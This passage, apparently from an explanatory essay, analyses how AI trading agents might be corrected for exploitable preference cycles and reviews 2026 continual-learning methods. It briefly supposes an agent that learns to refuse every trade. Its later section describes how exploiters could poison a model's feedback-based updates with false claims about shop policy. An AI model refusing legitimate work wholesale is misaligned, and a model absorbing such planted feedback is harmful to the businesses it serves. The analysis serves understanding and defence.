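Suppose both rates start at 40% and training cuts the rate for computers to 2%. If the rate for hotel rooms falls to 35%, g, the drop for hotel rooms divided by the drop for computers, is 5/38, or about 0.13, and the correction is mostly limited to computers. If it falls to 8%, g is about 0.84, and most of the correction has carried over to hotel rooms. Distinguishing 35% from 40% with reasonable confidence would take about 750 attempts before training and 750 after.

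A high g could still be misleading, because the agent might have learned to refuse any trade that returns it to something it owned earlier. That rule could lower the loop rate in every class of goods without removing any cycles from its preferences. To check whether its preferences had changed, researchers would ask it to choose between two goods at a time, with each pair in a separate conversation, and look for cycles in the answers. They should also make offers that the agent ought to accept, in case it has learned to refuse everything.

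The other axioms need their own tests. To test independence, researchers could offer the agent a choice between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $40, then between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. The second choice divides each chance of winning in the first by four, so an agent that takes the certain $30 should also take the 25% chance of $30. An agent could learn a perfect ranking of computers, hotel rooms and phone contracts and still fail this test, because a ranking of guaranteed outcomes doesn't determine how to value risky ones. Researchers could test completeness with the theatre ticket, the restaurant voucher and the extra dollar, and test beliefs with a Dutch book.

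If training spreads consistency as widely as Yudkowsky expects, an agent corrected on computers should improve on hotel rooms and, to some extent, on lotteries and bets. If optimisation corrects only the inconsistencies that cause losses when exploited, the gains should be largest for computers and shrink quickly for goods less similar to them. An agent that learned to score goods but not risks would improve on hotel rooms but not on lotteries. Repeating the experiment on models of several sizes would show whether g rises with capability, which matters more for future systems than its value in any one model.

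The last step follows experiments with the Go program KataGo. Its defended versions lost to new attackers every time, but some of those attackers took much more compute to train. Researchers would likewise give a new trader time to search the corrected agent for exploits, using truthful offers in any class of goods. They would compare the number of questions and offers it needed to find one with the number needed before the correction. If finding a losing loop took 300 questions before the correction and 30,000 after it, the agent would still have a cycle, but few traders would think it worth searching for.

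## Continual learning from deployment

Cursor takes about five hours to update its model's weights from a programmer's reaction, while most AI developers take months. A model capable of continual learning would keep learning while it served users, without losing what it had learned earlier. Several methods published in 2026 move in that direction. How much they would help the shop whose agent sold a lamp for $5 and bought it back for $7 depends on who teaches the model and where it stores what it learns.

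### Where a model can keep a lesson

Suppose the shop's owner notices the missing $2 and tells the agent never to buy back a lamp for more than it was sold for. The agent's software or its developer could put that lesson in any of four places.

| Place | Who benefits | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| The context | That conversation | The conversation ends |
| A stored memory | Agents that read the same notes | Someone deletes the note, or an agent fails to look it up |
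| A small add-on to the weights | Everyone whose requests run through the add-on | The developer removes or retrains it |
| The weights themselves | Everyone who uses the new version | Later training overwrites it |

A model changes for everyone only if its shared weights change or the developer attaches an add-on to every copy. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when Claude seems to remember a user, it is reading from a separate database, and its weights stay the same.

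The usual add-on is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 add-on for it has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, or less than 1% as many. A developer can therefore keep a separate add-on for each customer. Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which suit small changes but could not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

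An advantage of notes is that any user can write one, but an agent may not use them well. *When Memories Get Good*, an online essay, gives the example of a stored note about apples that Claude ignores and that Kimi, a Chinese model, always finds a way to bring up. A shop agent that ignored the lamp note would lose another $2, while one that always applied it might refuse a refund to a customer whose lamp was broken.

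### Learning from the customer's next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train a model on what users type after its replies. Nobody has to rate anything. The method compares the model's original reply with how the same model would have judged that reply if it had already seen the user's next message:

1. The model receives a conversation x and writes a reply y.
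2. The user answers with a message o.
3. The program gives the model the conversation again, this time with o included as a hint about what the user will say next. It doesn't ask for a new reply. It calculates how likely each token of the old reply would now be.
4. Each token gets a score, which is the logarithm of its probability with the hint divided by its probability without it:

A = log [π(token | x, o) / π(token | x)].

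5. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a yes or no answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only YES or NO. Given that complaint as a hint, the model is less likely to produce the extra words, so training discourages them. When the next message is unrelated to the reply, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email, the scores are close to zero and the weights barely change.

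Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations, which yielded about 50,000 replies with follow-up messages. The conversations had been filtered for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for corrections. Qwen3-8B's win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test in which an automated judge compares a model's replies with those of a reference model. It also followed checkable instructions slightly more often. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved much more on the first test, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard maths and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. When trained on unfiltered conversations, Qwen3-8B gained less, and its score on the hard prompts fell slightly.

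In the lamp example, the person who profits also types the next message. A customer offers $5, the agent accepts, and the customer writes "Great, thanks!" Suppose the agent's probability of accepting was 0.5, and the thanks raise it to 0.6. The score is log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, so training makes the $5 sale more likely. The same thing happens when the agent pays $7 to get the lamp back. If the customer leaves without typing anything, there is no o, and the method learns nothing from the sale.

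This follows from what the method optimises. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the score for a whole reply equals r(x, y) minus a normalising term, where r is the user's hidden reward. In the lamp trades, the user is the customer, who gains whatever the shop loses.

The shop could change the result by choosing who writes o. If the owner read the second chat and added "we sold this lamp for $5 yesterday", the hint would make accepting less likely, and training would discourage accepting. The developer might also add principles to the hint, such as that a buyer's thanks are not evidence of a good price. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention adding principles but did not test it.

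### Sorting feedback by how widely it applies

A complaint about one lamp may contain a lesson for every sale, for lamps only, or for nothing at all. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to separate these before training. Their system, called SLIFT, starts by splitting a user's message into separate points, and the original model labels each one by its relation to the task:

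- Fix, if every fully valid answer to the request must satisfy it. Corrections of fact and a length limit that the user had set are examples.
- Spec, if it picks out some valid answers over others, such as a request to explain something with a kitchen analogy.
- Null, if it gives no reliable direction, such as an unrelated request for a poem.

SLIFT then trains two LoRA adapters. The Generalist learns the Fix points as default behaviour, using a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' method. The Specialist learns from the Spec points to read the user's request and the Generalist's reply, then either keep the reply or request specific changes. If it requests changes, the Generalist revises its reply once. Null points cause no update.

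The Generalist's training has a second term that holds it close to the original model. It minimises

KL(new ‖ hint) + λ KL(new ‖ original),

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, "hint" is the original model with the Fix points in view, and λ sets the strength of the hold. This protects unrelated behaviour, but it also weakens every correction. Suppose the original model refuses to overpay for the lamp half the time and would refuse 90% of the time with the hint. With λ at 1 (an invented value), the loss is smallest when the odds of refusing are the geometric mean of 1 and 9, which is 3. The corrected agent therefore refuses 75% of the time, and still overpays in one case out of four.

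On a benchmark with simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while self-distillation from the whole message reached only 49.6. Four systems that stored past conversations as memories scored between 43.0 and 47.5, below the unmodified model. Keeping the two kinds of lesson apart seems to have helped, since a second model, Ministral3-14B, fell from 53.2 to 51.1 when Li and colleagues sent Spec points through the Generalist as well. When they removed the examples that taught the Specialist to leave a reply alone, the model's accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 69.7% to 57.6%, apparently because it began changing replies that were already right.

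An automated annotator judged the first feedback message fully usable in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones. Of the separate points that Qwen3-8B extracted from real feedback, 19.4% were Fix, the only type that could change its default behaviour, while 42.9% were Spec and 37.7% were Null.

SLIFT should handle the satisfied lamp customer better than self-distillation from whole messages. "Great, thanks!" doesn't describe a property the reply should have, so the labelling rules should make it Null. The agent would then not learn to sell cheaply, or to stop selling cheaply.

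The owner's complaint is harder to label. If the request given to SLIFT includes the instruction to make a profit, "don't pay more than we sold it for" is a condition on every valid answer and becomes a Fix. If the request contains only a customer offering a lamp for $7, the same sentence looks like an optional refinement and becomes a Spec. The lesson then goes to the Specialist, which receives only the current request and the reply, so it can't detect that $7 is too much unless one of them includes yesterday's sale.

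### Lessons from whole episodes

Both of these methods depend on somebody commenting on a reply. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, use a record of what the model did and what happened next, in plain text and without any reward. Their method runs in a loop:

1. The model works through a number of episodes, and the user's side records its actions and the results.
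2. The model reads the records one at a time and writes down lessons, with its earlier lessons in view. Its instructions ask for rules that are useful in general, not only in the present case.
3. It repeats this ten times with different random seeds, which produces ten lists of lessons.
4. The developer takes unfinished episodes and has the model choose the next action without any lessons. A frozen copy of the model, which has one of the lists in its context, shows how likely it would have been to choose the same thing. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's.
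5. The developer releases the updated model, which collects new episodes.

Step 4 trains the lessons from a written note into the model's weights. If the copy with the note refuses the $7 lamp 90% of the time and the model without it refuses 50% of the time, the KL divergence between them is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The divergence falls to zero when the model refuses 90% of the time without the note.

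Dong and colleagues tested this on two small puzzle games whose rules they withheld. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid with two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target on a six-by-six grid. The table shows how many unseen maps the models solved after one round.

| Setting | No lessons | Lessons in context | Lessons trained into weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, lessons | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
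| Sokoban, raw records in place of lessons | 7.5% | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Frozen Lake, the model's own lessons | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| Frozen Lake, lessons from a larger model | 7.3% | 18.0% | 22.7% |

Training on raw records barely helped, which suggests that most of the benefit came from writing the lessons. The lessons also carried over to new maps of the same game. However, pass rates remained low, and a game gives immediate feedback when the player falls into a hole, which a shop does not get when it buys back a lamp.

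Of the three methods, this one is best suited to a customer who doesn't complain, because the shop's own records could provide the result. An episode that covered a day's trading and ended with "lamp back in stock, cash down $2" would contain everything needed to write the lesson. The lesson is much harder to find if each chat is a separate episode. Nothing looks wrong in the $5 sale, and when the model later reads the $7 purchase, it has only its own notes from the earlier chat. Because the model is instructed to write general rules that apply beyond one case, it has probably not noted the price of one lamp and could miss the loss.

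A lesson can also be too narrow or too broad. "Don't pay $7 for this lamp" protects the shop only from repeating one trade. "Never buy an item back for more than you sold it for" protects it from every trade of that form, but not from a trader who swaps a lamp for a vase, the vase for a clock, and the clock for the lamp, with a small fee each time. The rule doesn't apply there because the shop never pays cash for anything it sold. "Decide what each item is worth and use that figure in every trade" would also prevent the three-way loop, but a model that had seen only the lamp would have little reason to write that rule instead of a simpler one.

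A lesson from a single episode can have a large influence. Each list applies to all the unfinished episodes used in training, so if six of the ten lists contained the lamp rule, it would shape about 60% of the training examples. This is useful for a rare exploit, which would have almost no effect on an ordinary update, but a wrong lesson would have just as much influence.

### Forgetting earlier corrections

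A model that keeps learning may lose what it learned before. Transformer traces this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, to small networks more than 35 years ago, and notes some evidence that larger language models might be more affected by it. New training changes the same weights that store earlier learning, so a model could lose a correction for circular trades while learning to write better emails.

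Even if each update weakens a correction only slightly, the loss adds up when updates are frequent. If each update removed 1% of a correction's remaining effect, half of the effect would be gone after 69 updates, or about two weeks at Cursor's pace of one update every five hours. The 1% is hypothetical, but a test that compares each version only with the previous one would probably miss a loss of that size.

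The 2026 experiments give some reason to think a model can learn new things without losing what it learned before. Dong and colleagues compared two ways of training the Frozen Lake lessons into the model. Its score on an unrelated instruction-following test stayed close to its starting level when it trained on its own attempts, but clearly declined when it trained on answers written by the copy that had the lessons. Kleine Buening and colleagues taught one model three preferences in turn, using 500 simulated interactions for each, and the model still satisfied the earlier ones after learning the later ones.

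Those three preferences were compatible. In a separate test, the simulated user wanted one style for the first 250 interactions and then the opposite, and the model quickly reversed what it had learned. That is desirable when a user has changed their mind, but a developer's correction could be undone in the same way. If the developer taught the agent to refuse low offers and its customers kept rewarding it for accepting them, the method would train the agent out of refusing, as if refusal were an outdated preference.

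Google Research has a different method for reducing forgetting, called "sleep", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. While awake, the model holds new information in fast, short-term components. During sleep, it takes no input, moves that information into previously unused parameters so that it doesn't overwrite older knowledge, and trains on examples it generates itself. When the model learned to translate into one unfamiliar language after another, its performance on the earlier ones hardly dropped, while a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning forgot them. Rich Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast about his new company, Oak Lab, and points to an algorithm called continual backprop.

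None of these tests measured whether a corrected preference cycle comes back. Translation is also a favourable case, because a model can learn Welsh without giving up Finnish, whereas learning a new price for a lamp means giving up the old one.

### Copies that learn from different users

Learning from different users can also make copies of a model behave differently. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for a simulated user who liked concise, casual replies. Another model, Qwen3-8B, played the user and judged the replies. It preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. Because the same model played both roles, these figures may overstate the improvement, but they still suggest that two copies with different users could behave quite differently within a few days.

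Some companies want models to keep learning from deployment. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes Noeri, a start-up that has raised $110 million and plans "many small, specialized intelligences, each tuned to a place, a people or a problem". *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, an October 2026 opinion article in Mint, describes a hypothetical law firm whose model adjusts its weights with every opinion the firm writes and every correction a partner makes.

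A trader can exploit copies that value the same thing differently, as with the two agents that had different prices for a bicycle. The expected gap between the highest and lowest values grows with the number of copies. If each copy's value for a lamp is a random draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1, the expected gap is about $1.13 for two copies, $3.08 for ten and $5.02 for a hundred.

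Whether trading on the difference between how two copies value a lamp counts as exploitation depends on who owns the copies. If one belongs to a lamp collector and the other to someone clearing out an attic, the trader is a middleman and everybody gains. If both work for the same shop, the shop loses the difference, even though each copy has consistent values. Learning from customers makes the second case more likely, because copies at two branches of the shop would come to value lamps differently depending on who visited.

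The evidence for divergence so far concerns style. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiments, the simulated users cared about tone and detail, and no one offered the copies a trade.

Combining the copies' lessons would bring them back together as one model. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes Patel as expecting great gains from a model that pools the experience of all its copies. But if one copy has learned that a lamp is worth $5 and another that it is worth $7, pooling their weights doesn't determine which is right. Averaging the weights might by luck produce an agent that always says $6, or it might produce one that says $5 or $7 depending on how the customer phrases the question.

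Divergence also makes testing harder. In the keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, scychan (2025) points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single base model that doesn't change. Mint makes the same point about safety evaluations, which developers run before release. A developer might run a thousand money pumps against a model on Monday and find nothing, but that result could be out of date by Friday, and each customer's copy would need its own test.

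### Exploiters as a source of training data

Exploiters may make up a larger share of a continually learning model's training data than of its users. Suppose 50 of a shop's 1,000 customers are exploiters, who always send a friendly message after a good deal, while only one in ten of the others writes anything after a sale. The method that learns from the next message then gets 50 replies from exploiters and 95 from everyone else, so exploiters supply more than a third of the training data although they are only 5% of the customers.

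They can also write whatever is most effective. A customer might reply, "Correct, your shop's policy is to pay $7 for lamps." Given that sentence as a hint, the model would assign a higher probability to its own acceptance, and training would reinforce it. Such a lie ordinarily costs the shop money on one sale, but once it has changed the weights or an add-on, it can also cost the shop money in conversations with other customers.

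Kleine Buening and colleagues write that users could exploit the updates to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, and that their method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". Their experiments used ordinary conversations and simulated users with harmless tastes, so they don't show how many hostile messages such an attack would take. The closest evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, whose model learned to behave differently with the 2% of simulated users who rewarded bad behaviour. Transformer considers it a good thing that today's models don't update with every piece of feedback, because bad actors could otherwise easily teach them to be racist.

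SLIFT's labels offer some protection, since a policy that contradicts the shop's instructions should count as Null. But the original model assigns the labels. If it treats the customer's claim about the policy as true during the sale, it may do so again when it sorts the feedback, and label the claim Fix. In Online Experiential Learning, an exploiter who controls a few episodes could fill them with evidence for a false rule, such as that customers who get $7 for a lamp always come back and spend $50. The model might then record the rule as a general lesson.

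*Agency and Coherence* predicts that exploiters have the opposite effect, because losing to them pressures an agent to become consistent. That pressure affects the agent only if it learns from its own financial records, and not from the messages of customers who profited. A shop could reduce the danger by training its agent only on the owner's comments and the shop's financial records, but it would then lose most of the plentiful, free data that makes these methods attractive.

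### The predictions for 2026

In August 2025, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a separate breakthrough. Transformer reports all three views.

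By late November, Douglas's prediction looked wrong if it meant that widely used models would keep learning by changing their weights. In October, Mint still described the weights of released models as static, though it said it was only a matter of time before models that change their weights were released, and guessed that safety concerns were the main obstacle. Google's October 27 post about its sleep method is the most recent statement on the subject from a large laboratory. Search Engine Journal discusses what would follow "if this design ships" and notes that the underlying paper had been public since June. The method works within a fixed architecture and under training rules that people set.

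A November preprint by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues describes a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of them directly, without ordinary training (The Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026). Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. The Rio Times found no independent replication. The researchers want a person to approve every model produced this way, which would restore some of the delay that continual learning is meant to remove.

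Under a looser definition, Douglas was closer to being right. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that learning through notes and summaries will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models get better at using them.
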